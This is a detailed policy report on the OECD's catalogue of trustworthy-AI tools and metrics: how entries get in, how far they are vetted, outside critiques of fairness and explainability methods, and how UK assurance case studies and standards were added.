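# The OECD Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI: its role in AI assurance and its partnerships

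## What the catalogue is, where it came from and how entries get in

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is a free online directory of software, guidelines, training material and measurement formulas for people who want to build trustworthy AI systems or check whether a system is trustworthy. It is part of OECD.AI, the OECD's website on AI policy. Anyone can search the catalogue or propose an entry.

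The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body founded in 1961, with 38 member countries. It has no power to regulate companies. Its staff collect data and compare policies, and its members agree on recommendations that each government applies in its own way.

One such recommendation contains the OECD AI Principles. In May 2019, 42 countries, most of them OECD members, adopted them as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the G20 endorsed them a month later. The OECD's *Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2021) lists five principles for AI systems and the people who run them: inclusive growth and wellbeing; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Five recommendations for national policy accompany them. In the catalogue, "trustworthy" means that a system respects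 the five principles. The principles are broad, so an engineer who accepts that a system should be fair still has to choose what to measure and what result would be good enough.

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets stated criteria, such as a law, a standard or a principle. A bank might measure how its credit-scoring system treats different groups of applicants, ask an auditor to judge the result, and publish the findings. In *OECD work to operationalise trustworthy AI*, Wyckoff (2022) set out five steps in order: define the relevant principles, assess the risks to them, mitigate those risks, monitor the results, and assure. The last step meant verifying, for example by audit or certification, and then communicating. Wyckoff wanted organisations to repeat all five steps at each stage of the AI lifecycle, from planning and data collection to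 operation.

### The problem and the 2021 framework

Tools for trustworthy AI already existed when the OECD took up the subject, but information about them was sparse and scattered. The OECD still gives this as the reason for the catalogue, and adds that it is "even more difficult to know which ones are the most effective". Its experts set out only to make tools easier to find and compare, not to establish whether they work.

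They belonged to a working group that the OECD formed in 2020, with members from government, business, trade unions, universities and the technical community. Its three co-chairs were a US government delegate, a Microsoft director and an IBM executive. The group went by several names, including the expert group on tools and accountability, and finished its mandate in early 2023, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Tools & Accountability* page.

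In June 2020 the group surveyed organisations about what they were doing to make AI trustworthy. It received 75 submissions, 51% of them from the private sector and 7% from the public sector. About six in ten concerned transparency or fairness, and four in ten concerned robustness and safety. The submissions were hard to compare. According to the group's account in the OECD's *What are the tools for implementing trustworthy AI?*, some organisations sent in things that others could reuse, some described a single application such as fraud detection, and some sent reports with little practical content. The group kept the reusable things, called them tools, and drew up a framework with seven dimensions for describing them, which the OECD published in June 2021 in *Tools for Trustworthy AI*.

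| Dimension | Examples of the fields in it |
|---|---|
| Description | Name, link, short summary |
| Origin | Organisation, stakeholder group, country, date |
| Categorisation | Technical, procedural or educational; type of tool |
| Scope | Target users, policy area, lifecycle stages, geographical reach |
| Alignment with principles | Relevance to each OECD principle and to the European Commission's requirements |
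| Adoption potential | Maturity, updating, licence, skills and money needed |
| Implementation incentives | Expected benefits, enforcement mechanisms |

The framework has no field for evidence that a tool does what its makers promise, and the OECD wrote that it was not designed to assess quality or completeness. The closest fields, on maturity and expected benefits, depend on whoever fills them in. When the group tried the framework on seven tools, staff from the organisations that made the tools categorised them, and the OECD labelled their estimates of the resources needed "subjective assessments". The benefit they claimed most often was a lower risk of AI system failure. That may well be right for some of the seven, but the finished table gives no evidence beyond the makers' claims.

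### Launch and partners

The OECD planned to turn the framework into a public database during 2021 and 2022. In March 2022, Wyckoff presented it as a coming "catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI". On 6 December, *OECD & Trustworthy AI* (Perset, 2022) gave the launch date as "December 2022 or January 2023 (TBC)". Because that date was provisional, the launch is best dated only to around the turn of the year.

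Five days before Perset's talk, the European Union and the United States had published the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022). The roadmap doesn't name the catalogue, though the two projects overlap and people sometimes connect them. The two sides borrowed the OECD's definition of a tool and announced a shared public repository of metrics and methods, which "could augment the ongoing OECD efforts in the area". They also planned to set criteria for choosing metrics and evaluating tools. The OECD had left evaluation out of its framework, so such a repository would have done something the catalogue was not designed to do.

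The OECD credits many partners but is vague about what most of them did. The best-documented partner at the start is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement, because Perset's slide on the catalogue includes the words "with US NIST". The slide doesn't describe the agency's role. The European Commission influenced the framework, to which the working group added "human agency and oversight" from the Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI. The OECD gives no specific contribution for Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, or for the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives.

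Business at OECD, which represents employers, wrote *Implementing the OECD AI Principles* for the working group as input to the framework and the database. The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit, represented civil society in the expert group, according to its *OECD Network of Experts on AI*. Business, civil society and the trade unions' advisory committee also help with the regular review of entries. The OECD thanks by name four contributors from a technology ethics programme at Duke University. Two British partners now on the list, the government's Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques and the AI Standards Hub, joined later and contributed case studies and standards.

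### What an entry is

The catalogue holds tools, metrics and use cases. "Tool" covers almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy, and the working group divides tools into three categories.

Technical tools address a property of the system, such as bias, explainability or security against attack. TrustEval, a US entry dated November 2026 in the catalogue, is open-source software for testing models that generate text and images. It produces new test data for each run, so a model cannot do well by having seen the test before. A second model judges the answers.

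Procedural tools, which include guidelines, risk management methods and codes of conduct, deal with how an organisation works. An independent practitioner project in Germany contributed the EU AI Act Obligation-to-Evidence Dataset, which matches duties under the EU's AI law with the evidence an auditor would expect. The dataset is close to assurance in the strict sense, but it is small. Its early release covers 14 obligations, some still under review.

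Educational tools inform or train people. The working group's examples in 2021 included the Danish government's Data Ethical Dilemma Game, which takes small businesses through common ethical problems with data. A tool can belong to more than one category. TrustedMCP, for example, is labelled both technical and educational. It is a directory that gives security grades, from A to D, to the connectors AI agents use to reach outside tools and data.

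A metric is a formula or method for measuring one property of a system. Another entry, the AI Bias Auditing Tool, shows one at work. A user uploads a table of decisions and picks a sensitive attribute, such as sex, and the software calculates the demographic parity difference:

difference = highest group approval rate − lowest group approval rate

If a lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the difference is 0.15, and zero would mean equal rates. The number is easy to compute and compare, but it doesn't show whether the lender approved the right people within each group, so someone still has to decide whether it is the right metric for a given case.

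Use cases describe someone's experience with a tool for a particular goal in a particular setting. The OECD suggests examples such as a transparency tool in fraud prevention or a bias-mitigation tool in disease detection. Each use case appears on the page of the tool it illustrates, and contributors say whether they tried other tools and how those compared. Use cases are the only part of the catalogue designed to invite evidence from people other than a tool's makers. They depend on volunteers, and some tool pages, such as one for a tool that trains engineers in ethical analysis, have had no use cases, only an invitation to submit the first.

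Visitors can filter the tools by type, origin and scope. Some entries also show the objectives and lifecycle stages that the tool serves, while others show neither. TrustEval's entry, for example, lists the stages "verify & validate", "deploy" and "operate & monitor".

### How an entry gets in

Many entries begin with a web form, which either the tool's maker or a third party can fill in. In its 2021 plan, the OECD expected submissions only from the organisations that created the tools. The OECD asks for a description of at most 80 words, at least one link, the submitter's relation to the tool, and details under headings that largely follow the 2021 framework. A use case can be up to 1,000 words long. The Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, reviews submissions before publishing them.

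The OECD also retrieves AI projects automatically from GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. It takes only popular projects, measured by stars (users' bookmarks) and forks (users' copies of the code), but gives two different thresholds on the same page. Its description of technical tools refers to repositories in the 99th percentile, while its description of the automatic retrieval refers to the 90th percentile "for each AI principle". Applied to the same pool, the lower threshold would let in ten times as many projects. The OECD does not explain the difference; the figures might describe different pools, or one might be left over from an earlier rule. Either way, the filter measures attention from programmers, which is some sign that code is usable but a weak sign that, for example, a bias test detects the bias that matters.

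For metrics, the OECD describes a similar process based on Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to their software and results. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* reports that Meta, the site's owner, retired it that month. The old address now leads to a page of popular papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Coursera notes that the surviving archives have had no new entries since the shutdown. In June 2026 Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, wrote about working on a revival in which AI agents read the papers. The OECD still describes the old process in the present tense. Unless it has changed its source without saying so, it can draw only on an archive that is no longer updated, and newer metrics have to come in through the form.

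ChatGPT labels the retrieved entries so that users can filter them. For GitHub projects, it fills in the relevant AI principles, purpose, lifecycle stage and target users, and the OECD says that a review follows "to ensure data quality". For metrics, it fills in fields such as the principle and target sector, but the OECD mentions no review of these labels. If a label is wrong, filtering can hide a tool from people who need it or show it to people who don't.

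Twice a year the OECD encourages organisations to add new initiatives and update old ones, and it says it removes any entry that goes two years without an update. Under the 2021 version of the rule, an organisation only had to respond to keep its entry. Both versions allow for the removal of abandoned projects, but neither provides for removing a tool that works badly if its entry is kept up to date.

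### What the OECD checks

The OECD's statements about whether it checks submissions are hard to reconcile. On the page that explains the catalogue, it writes that the Secretariat "vets submissions to ensure accuracy and objectivity", but in the disclaimer at the foot of the same page it describes the tools and metrics as "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries". In its disclosures, the OECD also warns that it and its partners "do not independently verify the accuracy, completeness, or validity" of third-party submissions. They ask contributors to do that themselves.

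It seems most likely that the Secretariat vets only the entries and that nobody vets the tools themselves. The check planned in the 2021 report was for "accuracy and neutrality of information", and the instructions for use cases ask for a neutral tone and no promotional language. Some descriptions in the listing also look edited. The entry for a checklist based on a well-known list of security risks from OWASP, a software security organisation, ends with a note that OWASP has not endorsed the checklist, and the entry for a Korean record-keeping kit includes a warning that it "does not certify compliance". Makers do not usually volunteer such caveats, though they may have written these themselves.

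This reading resolves only part of the conflict, because "accuracy" is listed both among the things the Secretariat ensures and among those the OECD does not independently verify. Perhaps staff only compare a description with the website behind it, which would be a check but not an independent one. The OECD has not explained this, so for assurance purposes it is safer to assume that accuracy has not been independently verified. An auditor can learn from the TrustedMCP entry that the service exists and which four checks go into its grades, but would have to look elsewhere to find out whether a connector with an A is secure.

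## The OECD accountability report, the G7 action plan and the first outside review, 2023

Before searching the catalogue, an auditor has to know which risk to look for and what to do with the result. Soon after the launch, on 23 February 2023, the OECD published a general scheme for this in *Advancing accountability in AI*, number 349 in the OECD Digital Economy Papers.

### Four steps for handling a risk

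The OECD starts from the idea that everyone who builds or uses an AI system answers for its proper functioning, as far as their role and their ability to act allow. In practice this means taking four steps, again and again, at each stage of the AI lifecycle. The OECD describes them roughly like this:

- Define the scope, context and criteria, including which principles matter at that stage and who has a stake in the outcome.
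- Assess the risks to individuals, groups and society, by their likelihood and the harm they would do. Small risks can add up to a large one.
- Treat the risks by stopping, preventing or reducing them, in proportion to their size.
- Govern the process: monitor it, document it, consult people about it, and make risk management a habit in the organisation.

Wyckoff's March 2022 version had five steps, ending with assurance. The new version has no separate assurance step. The OECD discusses audits in the chapter on governing, where it compares how much detail an auditor can see at different levels of access to a system.

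The OECD assembled the steps from existing frameworks, including ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk in any organisation; its own due diligence guidance, which advises companies on finding and dealing with the harm they cause or contribute to; and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Perset had argued in December 2022 that applying the due diligence rules to AI would bring "high returns for minimal effort", because some 50 countries already had the rules and a way of settling disputes.

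An OECD expert group then planned to map other standards and guidelines onto the four steps. In November 2023, a follow-up paper (OECD, 2023) concluded that all the risk frameworks it compared follow a similar process. The four steps therefore provide common terms for describing these frameworks.

The catalogue's place in the scheme is not very clear, even though an annex to the report lists the members of the expert group on tools. Neither the report's table of contents nor the OECD's summary of the report mentions the catalogue. The best evidence is a slide from Perset's talk, which seems to put the catalogue at the "treat" step. Metric entries now have a field for "risk management stage(s)", which the 2021 framework lacked, so the OECD has since tied at least the metrics to a process of this kind. Placing the catalogue only at "treat" would be too narrow, as an example shows.

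For example, a lender's credit-scoring system might treat women unfairly. To define the problem, the lender identifies fairness as the principle at stake and loan applicants as the people who could be harmed, and decides that both the score and the final decision matter. It also has to write down what would count as unfair, preferably before it sees any results. Procedural tools help with these tasks. A lender in the EU could start from the dataset of legal duties and evidence described above, if those duties apply to it.

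To assess the risk, the lender needs a metric. One entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the rejections with its share of the acceptances. In the entry's example, men are 54% of the rejected applicants and 68% of the accepted ones. If everyone else is a woman, then women are 46% of the rejected and 32% of the accepted:

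demographic disparity for women = 0.46 − 0.32 = 0.14

A positive number means that women are over-represented among the rejected. Suppose the lender accepted half of 1,000 applicants. Then 160 of 390 women got a loan (41%), against 340 of 610 men (56%). The metric doesn't explain the gap. The women may have had lower incomes on average, or the system may penalise career breaks, and these causes would need different responses.

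To treat the risk, the lender could use technical tools to rebalance the training data or adjust the model, and then measure again. It could also stop using the system. Governing means repeating the measurement as new applications arrive, keeping records, training staff and letting someone else check. The catalogue lists a governance platform and bias audits sold by the company Holistic AI.

The lender has to decide for itself whether 0.14 is acceptable. A ready-made threshold would make that decision easier.

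### The ministers in Takasaki

On 30 April 2023 the G7 digital ministers issued a declaration in Takasaki, Japan. Its fifth annex is an action plan on "interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI". Interoperability here roughly means that work a company does under one country's AI framework should also be usable under another's.

In the plan, the G7 (2023) ministers resolved to raise awareness of international technical standards for AI, help people take part in writing them, and encourage their adoption "as tools for advancing trustworthy AI". The OECD likewise counts standards as tools. The ministers also promised to try to hold a workshop or roundtable on risk management, auditing and possible certification schemes, which would cover the obstacles to adopting trustworthy AI, help for small firms that operate internationally, and the benefits of regulation and its alternatives.

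The ministers came closest to mentioning the catalogue when they welcomed collaboration with the OECD, UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, on "the development of metrics and tools for trustworthy AI". That phrase is very nearly the catalogue's title, and the drafters may have had it in mind, but the ministers did not name the catalogue or recommend any particular database. They also said they wanted to cooperate more in forums such as the OECD, including on generative AI, and to help developing countries adopt the OECD AI Principles.

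The plan has no deadlines or budget and assigns nobody responsibility for carrying it out. It is evidence that governments supported the OECD's line of work in 2023, but not that they endorsed the catalogue. The G7's later Hiroshima process produced something more concrete, a reporting framework for AI developers.

### What the World Privacy Forum counted

Neither the OECD nor the ministers had examined whether the tools work. Kaye and Dixon (2023) addressed part of that question in *Risky Analysis*, a December 2023 report for the World Privacy Forum. They reviewed tools that governments and international organisations publish, use or promote, and compared them with academic research on their methods.

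They sampled tools from different regions, leaving out corporate products and most state and local ones. The survey covers more than 30 tools and related documents from 13 countries, including Singapore's testing software and a self-assessment scoring system from a university in Ghana. They included some immature projects so that no region would be missing. They also interviewed researchers and reviewed literature from 2017 to 2023, mostly on fairness and explainability.

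The outside review's best-known finding is that more than 38% of a sample of 18 tools, or seven, "mention, recommend, or incorporate" at least one of three measures that researchers have criticised. The sample was small and not random, so the percentage is weak evidence about governance tools in general.

Kaye and Dixon count the catalogue's items separately, so the figure isn't a share of the catalogue either. They find "at least 12 items" that mention, recommend or incorporate such measures, but don't say out of how many. Elsewhere they write that a multilateral organisation's catalogue, presumably the OECD's, has 12 items recommending SHAP or LIME, two methods for explaining a model's output. If these are the same 12, the third measure, the four-fifths rule, added little or nothing to the catalogue count.

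### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from US guidelines of 1978 on hiring. It compares the rate at which an employer selects each group with the rate for the most successful group, and treats a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 60 of 100 male applicants and 45 of 100 female applicants, the calculation is:

0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75

The employer falls below the threshold. With hiring rates of 95% and 80%, the gap would still be 15 percentage points, but the ratio would be 0.84 and the employer would pass.

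Even in hiring, the four-fifths rule was never a complete test. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference may count as adverse impact and a larger one may not. Kaye and Dixon report that in June 2023 the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission called the rule "a check" and warned against relying on it alone. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, list statistical significance among its limits. For example, an employer who hires two of five men and one of five women gets a ratio of 0.5, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 1.

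Comparing hiring rates by sex and race separately can also miss disparities between combinations of the two. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants in each of four groups and hires 60% of Black men and white women but 40% of white men and Black women. The overall rate is then 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants. Both comparisons give a ratio of 1, but the ratio for Black women against the groups with the highest rate is 0.67. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering.

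Programmers have nonetheless built the 80% line into software for many other purposes. The lender above has a ratio of 41 ÷ 56, or about 0.73, which is below the line, so the software would report a problem. There may well be one, but the threshold comes from American hiring practice and nobody derived it for loans. Kaye and Dixon call such uses "off-label", like prescribing a drug for a condition it was not approved for. Watkins and Chen (2024) similarly argue that the field of responsible AI turned one part of US discrimination law into a general "disparate impact" metric, and so created potential for harm that the original rule did not have.

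### SHAP and LIME

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) measures how far each input to a model pushed a particular prediction above or below the average. It does this by examining how predictions change as inputs are included or left out, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *SHapley Additive exPlanations*. The method is based on Lloyd Shapley's 1951 idea for working out how much each player contributes in a cooperative game.

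Suppose a model gives the average applicant a credit score of 50 and a certain applicant 60, using only income and debt. With this applicant's income alone the score would be 70, and with the debt alone 45. Income adds 20 points if it comes first (from 50 to 70) and 15 if it comes second (from 45 to 60). Debt takes away 5 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second. SHAP averages over the two orders:

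income = (20 + 15) ÷ 2 = +17.5

debt = (−5 − 10) ÷ 2 = −7.5

Together they add up to the 10-point difference between this applicant and the average. The method is probably popular partly because its values add up this way. But they don't show how much a higher income would have changed the score, or whether the model is right to use income as it does. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the values meant. Some trusted the tools anyway because they were popular. The results also depend on which inputs the modeller counts as players.

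LIME, introduced in 2016, explains a single prediction by building a simpler model around it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* gives the steps. For a rejected loan applicant, the software would make many slightly altered copies of the application, collect the model's prediction for each, and fit a simple formula to the results, counting the closest copies most. The formula's weights are the explanation. Because the copies are random, a second run can produce a different explanation of the same decision.

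Manipulation is a more serious worry for an auditor. Kaye and Dixon point to a well-known attack that can make both methods fail at their stated purpose. Both test a model with artificial inputs, so a dishonest developer can build a model that detects those inputs and produces fair results for them, while still discriminating against real applicants.

"Off-label" describes SHAP and LIME less well than it describes the four-fifths rule. Shapley developed his values for games, but SHAP's developers adapted them to explain models, and LIME was designed from the start to explain predictions. The criticism about reliability is valid, because people use both methods on complex models and read more into the output than it supports.

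### Does a mention make a tool faulty?

The main weakness in both counts is that a mention of a method doesn't show that it is being misused. Fairlearn's documentation page *Common fairness metrics* discusses the four-fifths rule as an example of "very common misuse", yet a count of mentions would group that page with a program that silently certifies every ratio above 0.8. A tool for checking American hiring could also use the rule properly as a first screen. Some of the researchers Kaye and Dixon cite think that SHAP gives useful insights when people apply it correctly.

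The two headline figures don't separate tools that only mention a contested measure from tools that recommend it or build it in. To decide whether a tool is faulty, one would have to open it and check what it does with the measure, for whom, and with what warnings. I would therefore read the figures as a list of places to look for problems, which is still more than the catalogue offered its users.

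Kaye and Dixon make a stronger case about context. Specialists openly discuss the limits of SHAP, but someone who runs a fairness program may not know that it uses the four-fifths rule. Chile's 2022 requirements for government purchases of AI offer one way to address this. They call for an evaluation of the fairness metrics themselves, and the detailed guidance lets the public buyer, not the vendor, choose the metric.

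### Catalogue hosts as gatekeepers

Kaye and Dixon think whoever publishes a collection of tools is responsible for its quality. They praise the OECD's 2021 framework as a possible model for others and propose a stricter version. Each entry would state the context a tool is meant for, how valid and reliable it is for its stated purpose, who paid for it, and what happens to users' data. Users could add reviews, and hosts would require solid documentation before publishing anything.

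They suggest basing the testing on the plan-do-check-act cycle from ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management. A developer or host would first define the intended use and the point at which performance becomes unacceptable, then run tests, including deliberate attacks, have outsiders review the method, and publish the results where ordinary users will see them. They also urge the OECD to develop best practice for catalogues and NIST to build the evidence on tools.

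Testing and grading the tools would be expensive. A bias test that works for hiring in one country may fail for lending in another, so testing each tool once wouldn't be enough, and small developers might not be able to supply the paperwork. A grade from the OECD could also give people more confidence than the tests justify. Still, some readers already treat a listing as a grade. Holistic AI announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its products and introduced the list as "the approved tools", although the OECD disclaims any endorsement.

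Dixon and Kaye, who wrote the review, were not OECD staff, but both had ties to the organization. Dixon belonged to the expert group that drafted the OECD AI Principles and sits on several later ones. Kaye contributes to the group on risk and accountability, whose work later formed the basis for the OECD (2026) guidance on due diligence for responsible AI. Their report discloses these roles. The connection may have made them kinder to the OECD's framework than an outsider would have been, but they still counted the 12 items.

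In early 2026, more than two years later, the catalogue still listed SHAP twice, as a metric and as a tool. The metric entry called it a "theoretically sound approach" to interpreting complex models, with no warning beyond the OECD's general disclaimer. The entries for SHAP and LIME, a different method, both showed exactly 18,717 citations, so at least one of the numbers is probably wrong. The SHAP tool entry came with a credit risk use case from the chipmaker Nvidia, which promotes its own accelerated computing as the way to run SHAP at scale. Kaye and Dixon wanted entries to declare that kind of interest. Neither SHAP entry includes a reply to their criticism.

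The OECD is aware of the general problem. Its *What explainable AI is, why it matters* recommends SHAP and LIME for clarifying individual decisions but also notes that there is no standard way to evaluate explainability methods. Adding a similar sentence to the two entries would take almost no effort and require no testing programme.

Some newer entries do have a score. On 3 September 2026 the OECD's automated system added explainX, a toolkit for explaining models, with an "AI Validation Analysis" and a "Validation Score" of 4 out of 5. The score reflects relevance, meaning how well the toolkit's stated aims match objectives such as explainability and fairness. For fairness, the analysis relies on the project's own descriptions. Users could easily take "validation" to mean that someone had checked whether the toolkit's explanations are correct.

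## UK case studies and published standards join the catalogue, 2024

In June 2023 the UK government began publishing accounts from people who had used AI assurance tools in its Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques. These accounts might show whether a tool helped its users, which a relevance score cannot. The OECD added them to the catalogue as use cases, and in 2024 it also began to add standards from another British project, the AI Standards Hub.

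### What firms told the UK government

In 2022 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government unit, published *Industry temperature check*, a report on what companies said kept them from assuring their AI systems. The CDEI held ministerial roundtables, interviews, an online survey and a symposium with techUK, the technology industry's trade association, and looked more closely at recruitment, finance and automated vehicles.

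In all three sectors, a lack of knowledge and skills was a high-priority barrier. Not knowing which assurance techniques were available ranked high in finance, medium in recruitment and low in automated vehicles. Many recruitment firms buy their AI tools from outside suppliers and may assume those suppliers have done the necessary checks.

Participants asked for collections of techniques that would show what was relevant to their sector, and small firms suggested a library of free tools. Many also wanted certification or accreditation for companies that sell assurance, because they doubted that those services were consistent. The Portfolio gave them examples to learn from but no way to judge the quality of assurance providers.

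### What the Portfolio contains

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, launched the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* on 7 June 2023, with techUK's help for the first round. The CDEI explained in *From principles to practice* (2023) that even people who wanted to assure their systems often didn't know what techniques existed or how to apply them. The Portfolio lists eight kinds of technique and the lifecycle stages at which each can help.

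| Technique | What it involves | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Anticipating effects on, for example, equality, human rights or the environment | Scoping to live operation |
| Impact evaluation | Looking back at the effects once a system is in use | Live operation and retirement |
| Bias audit | Checking inputs and outputs for unfair bias | Development to live operation |
| Compliance audit | Checking a company against its own policies or outside rules | Every stage |
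| Certification | An independent body attesting that a product, organisation or person meets objective standards | Data gathering to live operation |
| Conformity assessment | Testing, inspecting or certifying a product before it reaches the market | Modelling to live operation |
| Performance testing | Measuring a system against set numerical requirements | Modelling to live operation |
| Formal verification | Proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement | Modelling to live operation |

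DSIT's definition of a bias audit includes checking the input data for unfair bias, but DSIT marks the technique only from the development stage onwards, after a team has gathered its data. A lender that followed the table literally could train a model before anyone had audited its loan records for bias. It might still catch the problem under "other ongoing testing", which DSIT marks for every stage.

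The techniques also differ in how independent they are. A company can carry out an impact assessment by itself, but certification always requires someone from outside the company. The CDEI found that firms mentioned impact assessments more often than any other technique.

The CDEI matched the case studies to five principles from the government's 2023 white paper. Under these principles, AI systems should be safe and secure, fair, and understandable, someone should be accountable for each system, and people should be able to challenge its decisions. The government expected existing regulators to interpret the principles in their own fields, so a match means that a technique may help with a principle, not that a regulator accepts it as proof of compliance.

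The Portfolio has outlasted the unit that made it. DSIT's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024), published on 6 February, announced the unit's new name. Less than a year later, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced that DSIT was distributing the unit's work among other teams, with AI assurance going to DSIT's AI Opportunities Unit. In July 2026, a new prime minister abolished DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, but did not specify who would take over AI assurance.

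### The link with the OECD

The OECD publishes case studies from the Portfolio as use cases, and DSIT refers its readers to the catalogue, which it calls a "one-stop-shop", for tools and metrics. An OECD analyst had spoken at the Portfolio's launch event, according to techUK's *Event Round-Up* (2023). The OECD's announcement of this arrangement uses the name the British unit adopted in February 2024, so it dates from that month or later. Some case studies were already in the catalogue by then, dated 11 September 2023.

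The OECD wrote that it gained "high-quality use cases" and that the UK gained a wider audience and a chance to inform international standards and practices. DSIT put more weight on the benefit to practitioners worldwide, who can compare tools in the catalogue and build on each other's work. techUK saw the OECD's recognition as a sign that the Portfolio could help companies work across different countries' rules.

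The OECD calls the case studies "vetted", while DSIT warns that including a case study "does not represent a government endorsement of the technique or the organisation". Both statements could be true if British officials checked how companies had written up their work but not the quality of the work itself. Neither organisation explains what the vetting involved. The use cases also appear on tool pages that end with the OECD's disclaimer that the tools are "not vetted or endorsed".

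### Two case studies on their way into the catalogue

Mind Foundry's *Using Continuous Metalearning to govern AI models used for fraud detection* is an AI company's case study of its own product. Mind Foundry worked with the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa on a model that flags suspicious claims. Fraudsters change their methods, so a model that works well at launch can get worse. Mind Foundry's software updates the model when it detects drift, meaning changes in the incoming data. It can learn a new kind of fraud from a few labelled examples, where older methods need hundreds or thousands. It also keeps a history of the data and model versions, so that an auditor can trace why the model behaves as it does.

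Someone monitoring a similar model can learn from this what such a system should do. They also learn that the product was built for models that process data in batches, for example hourly or daily, which is a practical limit.

The evidence that it worked is thin. Mind Foundry writes that the system improved the quality of the cases that went to triage and then to investigation, but gives no figures and no comparison with the insurer's earlier method. An invented example shows what is missing. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent. The old model flags 300 claims, of which 120 are fraudulent, and the new one also flags 300, of which 150 are fraudulent:

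flagged claims that are fraudulent: 120 ÷ 300 = 40% (old), 150 ÷ 300 = 50% (new)

fraud caught: 120 ÷ 200 = 60% (old), 150 ÷ 200 = 75% (new)

This would be a clear improvement, but 150 honest customers would still come under suspicion, and we would need to know who they are to judge whether the system is fair. Mind Foundry's sentence would also be true if the first figure had risen from 40% to 41%.

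Mind Foundry's *Continuous Metalearning*, on the company's own website, does report a 2% saving in 2022 on "capped indemnity spend", a measure of what the insurer pays out on claims, and an expected 4% saving for 2023. These figures are more informative, but they come from the vendor, and an insurer can reduce payouts by catching more fraud or by rejecting more honest claims.

The catalogue's version, the OECD's *Using Continuous Metalearning to govern AI models used for fraud detection* (2023), has nearly the same text as the British original but omits the part that relates the technique to the UK principle of accountability and governance. The omission probably seemed sensible for an international audience, but that part contained most of Mind Foundry's explanation, including drift detection and the model history. Catalogue readers get the benefits and limits but have to follow a link to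 find out how the technique works.

The use case also seems to be attached to the wrong tool. The OECD's *Continuous Metalearning* describes MOCA, an academic method for learning from a stream of data in which the task changes over time. Its developers tested it on a regression benchmark and two image classification benchmarks, not on insurance claims. Mind Foundry's case study doesn't mention MOCA. The product and the method share a general idea, and perhaps someone matched them by name. A visitor could easily conclude that an insurer had tried MOCA.

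The same omission matters more in the OECD's *Explainable AI for credit risk management* (2023), the use case in which Nvidia describes running SHAP, the contested explanation method, on its own chips. In the British original, Nvidia's *Explainable AI for credit risk management*, the company points out that the "why" behind a decision "is not causal" and consists only of numerical contributions from each input. SHAP's critics want users to see this kind of caveat, but it is missing from the catalogue because Nvidia put it in the part about UK principles.

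The catalogue entry keeps other caveats, including that the SHAP values are only approximate and that the results can be very sensitive to the input data. Nvidia's main claim is that a bank can explain a whole loan portfolio in minutes instead of days. That may make SHAP more practical, but it doesn't show that the explanations are right.

These two appear in the OECD's list of use cases next to very different material, such as a Spanish job board's description of its matching score and an assessment of a Dutch province's algorithm during a six-month pilot. The Dutch assessment is closer to what an auditor would look for, because it was done to examine the system. Readers have to open each entry to find out who wrote it and why.

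### What standards add

A case study describes what one company did, but an auditor also needs criteria that apply to other companies. These often come from standards. Scott's *Introducing CDEI's Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques to the AI Standards Hub* explains that standards provide the criteria for measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system is trustworthy.

The British Standards Institution (BSI), for example, sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets. According to DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), BSI uses the standard ISO/IEC 24027 to measure bias consistently. Auditors who measure bias in the same way can compare their results, but they may still disagree about whether a demographic disparity of 0.14, like that of the lender discussed earlier, is acceptable.

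Another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certification body checks the organisation against the standard, and an accreditation body checks whether the certification body is competent. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for these certification bodies. A certificate is evidence about how the organisation manages AI, and only indirectly about any particular model.

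The CDEI found that some firms adopted standards directly, while others used them only to decide what to check, such as robustness, and then devised their own methods. Firms that used no technical standards said this was partly because the field was hard to navigate. Adopting a standard can also take a lot of money and work, which is hardest on small firms.

The AI Standards Hub aims to make AI standards easier to navigate. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, leads it with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory, and the government supports it. By July 2023 the hub's database held over 300 relevant standards, according to techUK.

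### Which standards the Hub passes on

The Hub agreed to share part of this database with the OECD. Khullar, in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*, distinguishes four types of standard:

- Foundational standards settle terminology, so that a developer and an auditor mean the same thing by a word such as "bias".
- Process standards describe sound practices that an organisation can repeat, for example in managing risk.
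- Measurement standards set out how to test a system and compare the results.
- Standards for interfaces and network architecture help AI systems work together.

To be selected, a standard must be published and must focus on AI. The Hub keeps drafts on its own website, along with what it calls "AI-enabling" standards, which cover related subjects such as responsible data, cybersecurity and software engineering.

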